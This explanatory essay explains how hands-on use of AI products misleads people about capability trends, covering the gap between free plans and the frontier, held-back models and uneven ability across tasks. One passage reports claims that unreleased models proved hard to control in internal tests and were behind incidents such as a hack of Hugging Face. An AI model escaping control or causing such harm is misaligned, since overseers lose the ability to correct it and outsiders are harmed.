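# Why hands-on experience with AI tools misleads people about capability trends

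## The inference from personal use to a capability trend

Most people who use artificial intelligence (AI) tools judge how capable AI is, and how fast it is improving, from their own experience with the tools. They infer how the abilities of AI systems have changed over the years from one person's use of a few products on a few tasks. This inference is often sensible, but it can go wrong at several points, leading even careful users to think AI is improving more slowly or more quickly than it is.

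Two hypothetical users in 2026 might draw opposite conclusions about AI progress. One works in a lettings office and uses a free chatbot to tidy up emails. The emails were good enough in 2024 and still are, and the chatbot still occasionally gets a date wrong, so this user thinks AI has more or less stopped improving. The other is a programmer who spends all day using coding agents, which are AI programs that write, run and test code by themselves. Last year the programmer corrected their work line by line. This year the programmer describes a feature, goes to lunch and comes back to find it working. This user thinks AI is improving at a startling rate and will soon be able to do other office work in the same way.

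Neither of them is making anything up. In Axios' *The three realities of AI*, the lettings agent would count as a "doubter" and the programmer as a "power user". The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has described two such groups talking past each other.

Prominent commentators reason in the same way. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to make language models useful in producing his show. He had them rewrite automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post and help draft essays, and rated them five out of ten. He wrote that the experience had "extended my timelines", meaning he now expected to wait longer for AI that matches people in all areas. Eight months later, Matt Shumer (2026), who runs an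 AI company, drew the opposite conclusion in *Something big is happening in AI*. He wrote that he could describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and return to finished work. He predicted that people in law, finance, medicine and several other fields would have the same experience.

### What the words mean

Capability means what an AI system can do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, defines it similarly in its glossary, covering both the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them "in specific conditions". The conditions are easy to overlook, but nobody can answer "Can AI do my taxes?" without knowing which system is used, which papers it can access, how many attempts it gets, and who checks the result.

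A capability level is how good systems are at one moment, and a capability trend is how that changes over time. The lettings agent's complaint that the chatbot still gets dates wrong is about a level, while the belief that AI has stopped improving is about a trend. It is easy to move from a claim about the level to a claim about the trend without noticing, but a low level is compatible with a steep trend. A forecast goes a step further, since a trend describes change up to now and may not continue. Shumer tells readers that if a tool "kind of works" today, they can be almost certain it will work near perfectly in six months. Bengio and colleagues are much less sure. They think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically.

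The trend most people argue about is the one at the frontier. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not its maker has released it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier models by capability, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power, so last year's frontier model may be an ordinary one today. Companies can keep a model to themselves for months, and during that time nobody outside can have any personal experience of it.

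The model is only part of what people use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a user interface or a content filter. An agent is an AI model that acts in many steps, using tools such as files, a browser or a code runner, though according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the term has no widely accepted definition, which makes research harder to reproduce.

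An evaluator is a person or organisation that measures AI capabilities and reports the results. AI companies evaluate their own models, and independent organisations such as METR evaluate them too. Evaluators usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might contain several hundred faulty programs and give a point for each repair that passes an automatic test. Because the tasks and the rule stay the same, an evaluator can compare one system with another, or this year's systems with last year's.

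Benchmark scores can overstate or understate capability, according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). Scores can be too high because a task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also one that a developer can optimise for. An agent that has the ability may also score too low because it fails for an incidental reason, such as a web page that will not load. Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), adds that even a technically valid high score does not always translate into real-world usefulness.

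One remedy in the paper on open-world evaluations resembles what a thoughtful user already does. Evaluators give an agent a few tasks, help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and read through what it did instead of reducing the results to one score. The paper concedes that people easily dismiss such work as unscientific, but argues that it catches things standard benchmarks miss. If so, personal experience deserves consideration too. Evaluators still have the advantage of choosing the system and task deliberately and keeping a record.

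### Capability, product and personal gain

"How good is AI?" can be about what a system can do, what a product delivers, or what a person gains from using it, and the answers often differ.

A product may show only part of what its model can do, because companies wrap the same model in different ways. Ethan Mollick, in *A Guide to Which AI to Use in the Agentic Era*, separates the model from the app people use it in and from the "harness", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. His example is Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. In a chat window it answered questions, while inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it could write and test software for hours. Someone who knew only the chat window could not have guessed that it could do this.

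Price plans widen the difference. Jeroen Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, compared five popular assistants and found that the free versions run mostly on the maker's small, fast model, with limited access to the stronger one. Free plans also limit how much text the assistant can hold in one conversation. For ChatGPT, Vonk gives about twelve pages of input on the free plan, forty on a paid one and two hundred and fifty on the most expensive. A free user whose chatbot loses track halfway through a long conversation has learned about the plan's limits, but not much about what the best model could do with the same conversation. Products can also improve while the model stays the same, for instance when a company adds a memory that carries over between chats or a connection to the user's mail.

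Personal gain also depends on the person's skill, the time that checking takes, and what the person would have done without the tool. Patel wrote in 2025 that the model available then could "technically" rewrite his transcripts, but he kept paying a human to do it because the human learned his preferences over the months and the model did not. The model had the capability, at least in rough form, but he gained almost nothing from it. Gains also grow without any change in the model when someone spends six months learning which tasks are worth handing over.

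Users feel the gain from an AI tool most directly. They base their view of the product on that gain and their view of AI on the product, and either step can introduce an error before they infer any trend.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the inference from personal use looks like this:

1. The system I used stands for the systems whose progress I am judging.
2. The tasks I gave it stand for the tasks that matter.
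3. I perceive, remember and generalise from the results accurately.
4. The change I noticed over time matches the change in capability.

Therefore the trend is as it seems to me.

Hardly anyone states the premises, but the conclusion does not follow if any one of them is missing. The conclusion may still be true by luck, because errors can cancel out. For example, a user might try an outdated system and also overrate its work.

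Premise 1 fails when the user's system and the frontier improve at different rates. For example, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many people supposed, with a self-reported knowledge cutoff of April 2024. Anyone who knew AI mainly through voice mode would probably have noticed little progress, however much the frontier had advanced. Upgrading can cause the opposite error. A person who uses a free plan in January and starts paying in March may mistake a difference that already existed in January for two months of progress.

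A little mathematics makes the pattern clearer. Pretend that a single number, *C*(*t*), can express what frontier models can do at time *t*, and that a user meets a system as good as the frontier was *d* years earlier. The user then sees *C*(*t* − *d*), and the rate of progress that the user sees is

*C*′(*t* − *d*) × (1 − *d*′)

where *C*′ is the frontier's rate of progress and *d*′ is the rate at which the lag *d* is growing. If the lag is constant, *d*′ is zero. The user then underrates the level but gets the trend right, only late. If the product stays on the same old model, the lag grows by one year every year, *d*′ is one, and progress seems to have stopped altogether. If the lag shrinks, *d*′ is negative and progress looks faster than it is. So a user can be well behind the frontier and still have a fair idea of the trend, provided the distance stays the same.

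Premise 2 concerns tasks. Once a chatbot can write a competent four-sentence email, a better model has little room to improve on it, so a person who never asks for anything harder will see a plateau. A programmer can make the opposite mistake, because AI is better at some tasks than at others that people find no harder (researchers call this jaggedness), and it need not improve at the same rate on all of them. If it has improved faster at coding than at reviewing contracts, a programmer who generalises to lawyers will overrate progress in law. Shumer does generalise, writing that AI "gets better at everything simultaneously", though he also draws on conversations with partners at large law firms, who had told him much the same about their work. He objects that judging AI by free ChatGPT is like judging smartphones by a flip phone. That objection concerns premise 1, but his own case is weakest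 on premise 2.

Even when people test the right system on the right tasks, they still have to notice and remember what went well and what went badly. One absurd answer can outweigh hundreds of correct ones in a user's memory and keep a tool's reputation low long after its maker has fixed the fault. Unnoticed mistakes have the opposite effect and make a tool seem better than it is. Someone who never reads a forty-page lease will count a fluent summary of it as a success, even if the summary gets the break clause wrong. If newer models make fewer errors, but their better prose also makes the remaining ones harder to notice, the number of errors will seem to fall faster than it does.

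The podcaster Rob Wiblin recounts that Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. New models had come out in between, so the agents had surely improved somewhat. But a modest gain in capability can feel like a leap when it makes an agent useful for the first time. An agent is useless if correcting its work takes longer than doing the work by hand, and a slightly better one may be very useful. There is a hint of this in Shumer's account. He writes that "something clicked" in 2026, and then compares it to noticing that the water has been rising around you all along.

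Daily use can just as easily hide progress, because people give better tools harder work. A programmer who handed over ten-minute jobs last year and hands over half-day jobs now may see about as many failures as before and feel that nothing has changed. People also use AI differently now. In July, Willison (2026) noted that Mollick's series of guides had been all about chat a year earlier but now dealt mostly with agents that do many hours' worth of human work in one go. Someone who compares a conversation in 2025 with a delegated job in 2026 is therefore looking at two different kinds of use.

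### What people decide on the strength of it

Voters choosing between a candidate who wants to slow AI down and one who wants to speed it up need some idea of how fast it is already advancing, and many will get that idea from the tool on their phone. The same goes for private decisions. Shumer ends his article by advising readers to build up savings, be wary of new debt that assumes today's income, and reconsider steering their children towards a degree and a stable professional job. Whether this advice is good depends on the trend behind it. Readers may give up a sound career for nothing if they overestimate the trend, or spend years training for work that AI will do by the time they finish if they underestimate it.

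People also use their own experience to decide which warnings to believe. In November 2026 Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, announced that he now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. A reader named Jim asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI "in and day out", and added, "I do, and this is not what I am seeing at all." Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agreed that AI was still worse than people at almost everything. The latest models could solve Millennium Prize problems (famous open questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar reward), he said, but could not be his video editor. He disagreed about which tasks matter. His forecast rests on AI getting good at AI research, which has clear measures of success, and then speeding up progress on everything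 else. Jim's job, if it is like most people's, involves very little AI research, and neither does Patel's. Patel changed his mind because of AI's results in mathematics and reports from inside the AI companies, while his 2025 complaint about the tools he used himself still stood.

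## Which system the user has met

In April 2026, a person talking aloud to ChatGPT and a person typing instructions to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, could both have believed they were using an up-to-date OpenAI product, but the models behind the two products were about two years apart. If each had told a friend what AI could do, only the Codex user would have been roughly right. Premise 1, that the system a person used represents the systems whose progress they are judging, was false for the ChatGPT user, who had no easy way of finding out.

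### Two groups talking past each other

Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla, used the same two products as an example in a post on X that month. He thought one group had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and let it shape their views too much. They laugh at clips of chatbots making odd mistakes. The other group pays for the strongest agents, such as Codex or Claude Code, and uses them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. Karpathy thought both groups were describing something real. In the passage Willison quotes, the voice mode will "fumble the dumbest questions" while the top paid version of Codex spends an hour coherently restructuring an entire code base.

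People in the second group have a strong system and use it for technical work. Karpathy expected someone who pays $200 a month but asks only for writing advice to miss most of the recent improvement, which was largest in technical fields. The groups probably differ in skill too, since a March 2026 Anthropic report cited by Axios found that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. So the system explains only part of the disagreement, and we can't tell from Karpathy's post how large a part. He also relied on what he saw on his own X timeline, not a survey.

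### What stands between a user and the frontier

The simplest difference between users is when they last tried an AI tool. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) counts three big jumps in the abilities of coding agents and large language models (the models behind chatbots) in the year to November 2026. The first came in November 2025 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Willison writes in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* that with these models the two companies' coding agents, which had made frequent mistakes, became dependable enough for everyday work.

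A programmer who gave up on coding agents in October 2025 may therefore have judged that month's agents correctly and still be out of date. Karpathy came close to doing this. 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), a Chinese account of his change of mind, reports that he thought that month that really useful agents might take another ten years. By the following March he had more or less stopped writing code by hand. Because progress came in jumps, a user who spent four months away from the tools might have missed almost nothing or a whole jump.

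The system a user meets also depends on their plan. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* gives OpenAI's figures for mid-2026, when more than 50 million of the more than 900 million people using ChatGPT every week were paying subscribers, or about one in eighteen. The rest mostly get the smaller models and shorter conversations that Vonk found on free plans. The software developer Martin Fowler deliberately uses free chatbots to see what most people see. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reported in October that they were useful most of the time, but that their unreliability undermined much of that usefulness.

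Like any lag, the gap between free and paid plans distorts users' view of the trend only when it changes. OpenAI changed it in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Until then, users could pick a model from a menu, though they more often kept the default. With GPT-5, an automatic router chose for each message between a fast model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The router broke for part of the first day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote afterwards that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Many early users were in effect judging the faulty router rather than the new model.

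Altman also published figures on how many people used reasoning models. Before the launch, fewer than 1 percent of free users and 7 percent of subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, did so on a given day. Within days of it, those shares rose to 7 and 24 percent. OpenAI had first offered subscribers a reasoning model in September 2024, so eleven months later 93 percent of Plus subscribers were still not using one on a typical day. Anyone the router switched to a reasoning model would have seen ChatGPT improve sharply overnight, though much of that improvement was nearly a year old. The amount of reasoning also matters. Some products let users set how much effort the model puts into an answer, and a person who leaves the setting low for a hard question may blame the model for a mistake it would have avoided with more time.

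Unlike a lapsed habit, voice mode misleads people who use it every day. Willison suggests this is because it feels like the AI you can talk to should be the smartest one. Karpathy guessed that OpenAI had "slightly orphaned" the feature, but regular users get no hint of this. Their app is up to date, it comes from a leading company, and talking to it seems more advanced than typing.

Whether a model runs in a chat window or as an agent can matter as much as which model it is. Willison describes Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as incremental improvements that happened to cross the threshold at which coding agents became dependable. He also gives every new model the same joke test, drawing a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, an image format written as code. Opus 4.5 drew a bird that looked like a duck on a very odd frame, and GPT-5.1 drew a broken bicycle. In the same month that agents became fit for daily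 work, a person who tried the two models only with requests like this one would have seen just a slight improvement in the drawings.

An agent also needed a good enough model to be useful, and Claude Code was already nine months old when Opus 4.5 came out. People outside programming had little reason to try such tools until OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became popular in early 2026. Karpathy passed on a suggestion that OpenClaw caused such a stir because it gave a large group of non-technical people, who knew AI only as the ChatGPT website, their first contact with the latest agentic models. If that is right, they experienced in a few days a change that programmers had experienced over months.

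### Models that companies hold back

An outsider with money and a little curiosity can close all of the gaps above, but still can't use a model that its maker has not released.

Access to the strongest models was restricted to varying degrees in 2026. OpenAI first gave its model Sol to trusted partners and selected organisations, and to everyone else later. Anthropic's Fable, by then one of the two leading public models, went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June under US export controls. Its more powerful sibling, Mythos, stayed with a small number of trusted organisations. Axios describes the result as a hierarchy inside the hierarchy. When Fable went offline, the best AI available to subscribers suddenly got worse, even though the frontier had not moved.

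By November, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, because researchers had found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

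The sources are anonymous and Mills puts no number on the gap, so "far more powerful" is hard to turn into months of progress. There is much better evidence that a gap exists, because the companies have published some of the models' results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. OpenAI's *the work now within reach* reports that one of the company's internal models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem. These results are in mathematics, though, and give little idea of how much better the same models would be at drafting a tenancy agreement.

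OpenAI also reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures how long the agents ran, not how much of their work was useful, but it shows that the people who build these systems work with them in a way that very few customers do.

### How many people have met what

In October 2026 Karpathy went from two groups to four and gave a figure for each. The figures below come from accounts of his post in InternetUA's *Лише п’ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, and in 凤凰网.

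| Contact with AI | Karpathy's estimate | What these people typically see |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | About 6 billion | AI as something in the news |
| Occasional use of free chatbots | 1 to 2 billion | A better search engine and a writing aid |
| Professional use of frontier models | About 20 million | Agents that finish complex projects from one instruction |
| Access to the strongest internal systems | About 5,000 | Thousands of agents working together for weeks |

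These are one person's rough estimates and should not be treated as statistics. 凤凰网 compares them with a Microsoft report that 18.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. A little over five billion people are that age, so this is about a billion users, at the bottom of Karpathy's range for the second group. OpenAI's 50 million subscribers are more than twice his 20 million professional users, as one would expect if many people pay for a chatbot but use it for simple tasks such as tidying up emails. Nobody outside the companies can check his figure of 5,000, but Karpathy joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026, so he was in a better position than most people to guess.

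Even if every figure is wrong by a factor of two or three, the proportions are lopsided. There are fifty to a hundred casual users for each professional user of frontier models, and some four thousand professionals for each insider. A poll that asks people how good AI is in their experience therefore mostly measures experience with free chatbots. In the passage Fowler quotes, Karpathy writes that most professionals still see "only a modest uplift" while a small sliver feel "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". InternetUA adds a group in between, made up of managers and people whose work depends on dealing with others in person. They may understand where AI is heading and still feel no effect on their own jobs.

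### Paying users are behind as well

Shumer called free ChatGPT a flip phone, and someone at OpenAI or Anthropic could say the same of his own agent. If the frontier includes unreleased models, no customer has reached it, and it may seem pointless to rank customers by how close they come.

The objection is correct that nobody can learn from a subscription how good the best existing systems are, but some customers are much further behind than others. A programmer using the best public agent is usually some months behind, because companies hold back their newest models for that long. The person talking to ChatGPT in April 2026 was about two years behind.

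The trend the programmer sees depends on whether their lag is changing. Suppose the best public model is three months behind the frontier in January and six months behind in December, while the frontier moves at a steady pace all year. In the formula from the previous section, *d*′ is then about 0.25, and the programmer sees three quarters of the real progress. This error is modest, smaller than many others a user can make. If companies kept all new models to themselves, *d*′ would rise to one, and even someone who always used the best public model would see a plateau. The debate that Mills reports is partly about whether this will happen. If it does, outsiders would have to rely on published results like the mathematical proofs, and the companies choose which results to publish.

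### When the everyday product is the right one to judge

People often don't need to know about the frontier. The lettings agent's chatbot is better evidence of what AI is doing to ordinary work this year than an unreleased model that proves theorems. *U.S. chatbot use passes 50 percent* summarises a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026, in which search was the most common use of chatbots, at 42 percent. Work tasks came next, at 38 percent of employed adults. Fowler accepts that the free chatbots he tries are not frontier tools, but replies that most people don't use frontier tools either.

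Premise 1 allows for this, since it concerns the systems whose progress a person is judging, which need not be the best ones. Here, heavy users are the ones who misjudge ordinary workplaces. Fowler had just come back from Foocamp, a gathering run by the publisher O'Reilly, which was full of people amazed by what the models could do. One participant said that large companies had acquired a Swiss army knife and were using only the toothpick. Fowler saw decent reasons for the companies' caution: a factory that stops is a bigger problem than a website that goes down, security worries remain, and many firms' data isn't ready for an agent to use. He noticed that people at Foocamp hardly talked about the data problem. Judging the average workplace by that weekend would have been as wrong as judging the frontier by a free chatbot.

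People can't judge the risks of the strongest AI systems by trying the chatbots on sale, because an unreleased model can affect people who never use it. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety events, including the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Free ChatGPT is also a poor guide to its own future. OpenAI gave subscribers reasoning models in September 2024, and by August 2025 its router was automatically giving free users access to reasoning models too. A free user who wondered in late 2024 what free ChatGPT would be like a year later would have learned more from an afternoon with a friend's paid account than from another month with their own.

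## Uneven ability and the tasks a user happens to try

Two people can use the same model in the same week and come away with opposite opinions of AI. Suppose one asks it to read old gas meters from photographs, the other asks it to fix faulty programs, and it is poor at the first task and excellent at the second. Both people have an accurate idea of what happened, so premise 1 holds for both. The problem is premise 2, that the tasks a person tries represent the tasks that matter.

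An AI system is jagged when it is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. For example, a system that proved a theorem but got a simple sum wrong would be jagged. Doing better at addition than at proving theorems isn't jaggedness, because people also find addition easier.

Jaggedness is different from unreliability, which means sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing at the same task. A model that proves every theorem and misreads every clock is very jagged but perfectly reliable. A model that succeeds on six of every ten attempts at any task is unreliable but not jagged. A generally weak model does badly at everything, and a few tries at almost any task will show it. Users can detect unreliability by repeating a task, but they have to try different tasks to notice jaggedness, so someone who uses a tool for the same few tasks every day for years may never notice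 it.

In practice, jaggedness and unreliability are hard to tell apart. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the unevenness as local and opaque, so that a small change in wording, length or formatting can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake. Someone who types roughly the same request twice and gets only one good answer will probably blame chance when the wording made the difference.

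### The experiment behind the term

The term "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment, published in its final form as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7 percent of the firm's consultants below management level, to work without AI, with GPT-4 (the strongest model available at the time), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. They also randomly assigned each consultant to one of two kinds of work.

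About half of the consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and worked through 18 tasks, from first ideas to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more of the tasks and worked 25.1 percent faster than those without it. Graders who did not know which consultants had used AI rated the GPT-4 users' answers about 32 percent higher in quality.

The other half advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most room to grow. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and a set of interview notes containing details that changed the answer. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given all of this material. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5 percent chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 percent of those with GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who also had the introduction to prompting. The difference between the two AI groups may be due to chance.

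All of these people used the same version of GPT-4, but consultants in the shoe group had good reason to rate it highly and those in the brand group had good reason to rate it poorly. Many in the brand group may not have realised how badly it had done, since graders found the recommendations written with AI more persuasive, even when they were wrong.

The researchers designed the brand task so that consultants could do it but GPT-4 would struggle, and they revised it after trial runs until it met both conditions. The experiment includes only this one such task, so it shows that ordinary consulting contains tasks of this kind but not how common they are. The experiment also measured consultants working with AI, so the size of the loss depended partly on how readily they trusted the AI.

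The frontier has moved a long way since. Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that very hard mathematics had been outside it until recently, and that AI was still bad at relatively simple visual puzzles. AI has since improved at those too. By February 2026, a version of Google's Gemini 3 scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles, according to Stanford HAI. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) looks for jaggedness at a finer scale, comparing how well models produce ideas in general with how well they produce scientific ones. It suggests combining models with different strengths.

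### Putting numbers on it

The consultants' experiment compared two kinds of work. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure jaggedness over any number of tasks. For each task *i*, the Google DeepMind researchers subtract the average human score *μ*ᵢ from the model's score *x*ᵢ, and divide by *σ*ᵢ, the standard deviation of human scores (a measure of how widely people differ):

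*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

A *z* of 2 means the model is two standard deviations better than the average person. They cap *z* at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one wildly superhuman result doesn't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the model's own *z* values across *N* tasks, where *z̄* is their average:

*J* = √( (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² )

*J* is zero if the model is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them, so a uniformly weak model counts as perfectly smooth. Subtracting one generation's *J* from the next generation's shows whether models are getting smoother or more jagged.

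Their worked example uses two successive Google models and two benchmarks, one of competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and one of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, *z* | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual puzzles, *z* | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average *z* | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index *J* | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Someone who tried both models only on mathematics would have seen a gain of 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 1.49 for someone who tried only visual puzzles. The older model already got 13.2 of the 15 mathematics questions right, which left little room for improvement.

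Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and two tasks are too few to describe a model. The result also depends on whom the model is compared with. The mathematics baseline is expert performance, so comparing the model with ordinary adults would increase its lead in mathematics and raise *J*. Once a model is past the cap, it can improve a great deal without changing its *z*. The researchers also propose comparing a model's measured jaggedness with the jaggedness its users perceive. The two could differ because people prompt badly or because the benchmarks leave out tasks people actually do, but the paper has no data on this yet.

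Stanford HAI has collected similar contrasts. The best-known is between the gold medal that Google's Gemini Deep Think won at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and models' results on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks. In March 2026, the best model read about half the clocks correctly, compared with about 90 percent for people. When models got the time wrong, they were typically off by one to three hours, while people were typically off by three minutes.

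AI systems have improved at both Olympiad maths and clock reading. AFP (2026) reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks at the next Olympiad. The top ClockBench score was 13.3 percent when the benchmark first came out in 2025, according to The Decoder, so clock reading improved quickly in the months before March 2026, although it was still poor.

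The pair is also partly a contrast between products, since GPT-5.4 had the top clock score and Gemini won the medal. Claude Opus 4.6 is a clearer example of uneven ability within a single system. It led a popular ranking based on users' votes in March 2026 but read only 8.9 percent of the clocks.

Robots show a similar gap between controlled and messy conditions. Stanford HAI reports a success rate of 89.4 percent for robot manipulation in simulation, compared with 12 percent for real household tasks.

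Ability can be uneven within a single field too. By 2025 the best agents had almost matched the human baseline on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Yet in November 2026, Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 as fully solving 40 percent of 30 programming tasks for Android phones. With so few tasks, the true figure could plausibly be between 24 and 56 percent. Even so, two programmers with the same agent could reasonably disagree about how good AI is at programming.

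### Why ability is uneven

Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and the training strengthens whatever led to good scores. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy says this requires a task that the model can restart and attempt many times efficiently, and an automatic way to score each attempt.

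Repairing a program meets all three conditions because a computer can run the tests thousands of times, but reviewing a contract does not, since a good review and a bad one may look alike until a dispute arises years later. Wei similarly expects AI to be much smarter at tasks whose answers are easy to check (*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*).

This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because models were bad at reading clocks even though checking their answers is trivial. Being able to check a task makes practice possible, but a developer still has to decide that the practice is worth paying for. Karpathy's example is chess. According to *Jagged Intelligence*, a set of notes on his views, chess ability jumped from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 largely because someone at OpenAI added a lot of chess data, though many people attributed the jump to the model's size alone.

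Developers' priorities also show up in benchmark scores. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the differences between models that remained after accounting for general capability. The main remaining pattern was strength at agent tasks combined with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models that fitted it best were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI thought this matched Anthropic's known focus on coding agents. The analysis dates from around the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025, and Anthropic's models have since become much stronger at advanced mathematics, so such a weakness need not last.

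Some weaknesses come from what a system lacks. To read a clock, a model has to find the hands, tell them apart, judge their angles and do some arithmetic, and a mistake at any step makes the answer wrong. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which researchers trained models further on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar styles of clock but not on photographs of real ones or on unusual dials, so the extra training did not overcome the difficulty of combining several visual cues.

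Memory is another weakness of AI tools, and it is why Patel kept paying a human editor. Tests of learning from video show a similar weakness on a smaller scale. After watching an educational video, human experts improved their scores on related questions by 33.1 percentage points. The best model on this measure in 2025 improved by 15.6 points, and about a third of the models scored lower after watching than before.

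### Ten task types and two models

Suppose a company replaces an older model with a newer one. The invented figures below give the percentage of jobs of each type that each model does acceptably.

| Task type | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a short email | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Summarising a news article | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Translating a letter | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Reading a clock in a photograph | 20 | 20 | 0 |
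| Learning a client's preferences over weeks | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reviewing a contract | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Finding an error in a spreadsheet | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Repairing a faulty program | 45 | 85 | +40 |
| Solving a competition maths problem | 40 | 80 | +40 |
| Building a small app | 5 | 45 | +40 |
| **Average** | **50** | **64** | **+14** |

A lettings agent who uses AI to write emails, summarise articles and translate letters sees no progress, while a programmer who uses it to repair programs, solve maths problems and build small apps sees a gain of 40 points, nearly three times the average. Both are right about the tasks they tried. More use on the same tasks wouldn't bring their estimates closer together. After ten thousand emails, the lettings agent would know the success rate for emails to within a fraction of a percent, but would still not know how well the tool builds apps.

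There are 120 ways to choose three task types out of ten. If users chose at random, they would have an even chance of picking one of the 60 combinations whose average gain is within three points of the true figure. Another 35 combinations show less than half of the real progress, including ten that show none, and the remaining 25 show a gain of 20 points or more. But people's jobs determine which tasks they try, and the tasks in one person's working day tend to resemble each other.

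Models also perform inconsistently, so a few trials can mislead a user about which one is better. A solicitor who gives an older and a newer model three contracts each to review has about a one in four chance of seeing the newer model do worse, even though it is better at contracts.

The general rule is short. Let *w*ᵢ be the share of a user's attempts that go to task type *i*, *v*ᵢ the share that type deserves in the question the user wants to answer, and *g*ᵢ the gain on it. The user sees Σ *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ, the right answer is Σ *v*ᵢ*g*ᵢ, and the error is

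Σ (*w*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ) × *g*ᵢ

The error is zero if the user's mix of tasks matches the mix that matters. It is also zero if every type of task gains equally, because both sets of shares add up to one. Otherwise, premise 2 holds only if errors on different tasks happen to cancel out.

The right weights depend on the question. A person who wants to know whether AI is changing their own job should use the tasks in that job, and for them *w* and *v* are nearly the same. The lettings agent's only mistake is generalizing from their own work to AI as a whole.

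### What people ask AI to do

Few people have a mix of tasks like the programmer's. The Pew survey that found search to be the most common use of chatbots counted people, so it doesn't show how much of their use went to each kind of task.

OpenAI's study *How people use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified messages from personal accounts up to mid-2025. Practical guidance, looking up information and writing made up nearly 80 percent of conversations, while programming made up only about 4 percent of messages. The study left out company accounts and separate coding tools, so it understates how much programming people do with AI. But it describes the typical ChatGPT user well enough, and that person rarely tries programming, the kind of task where automatic checking has helped AI improve most.

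Most people's *w* therefore gives a lot of weight to everyday questions and short texts. AI tools may well have improved at these tasks too. Someone who asks about a medical test result may get much better advice than they would have a year earlier, but have no way of telling.

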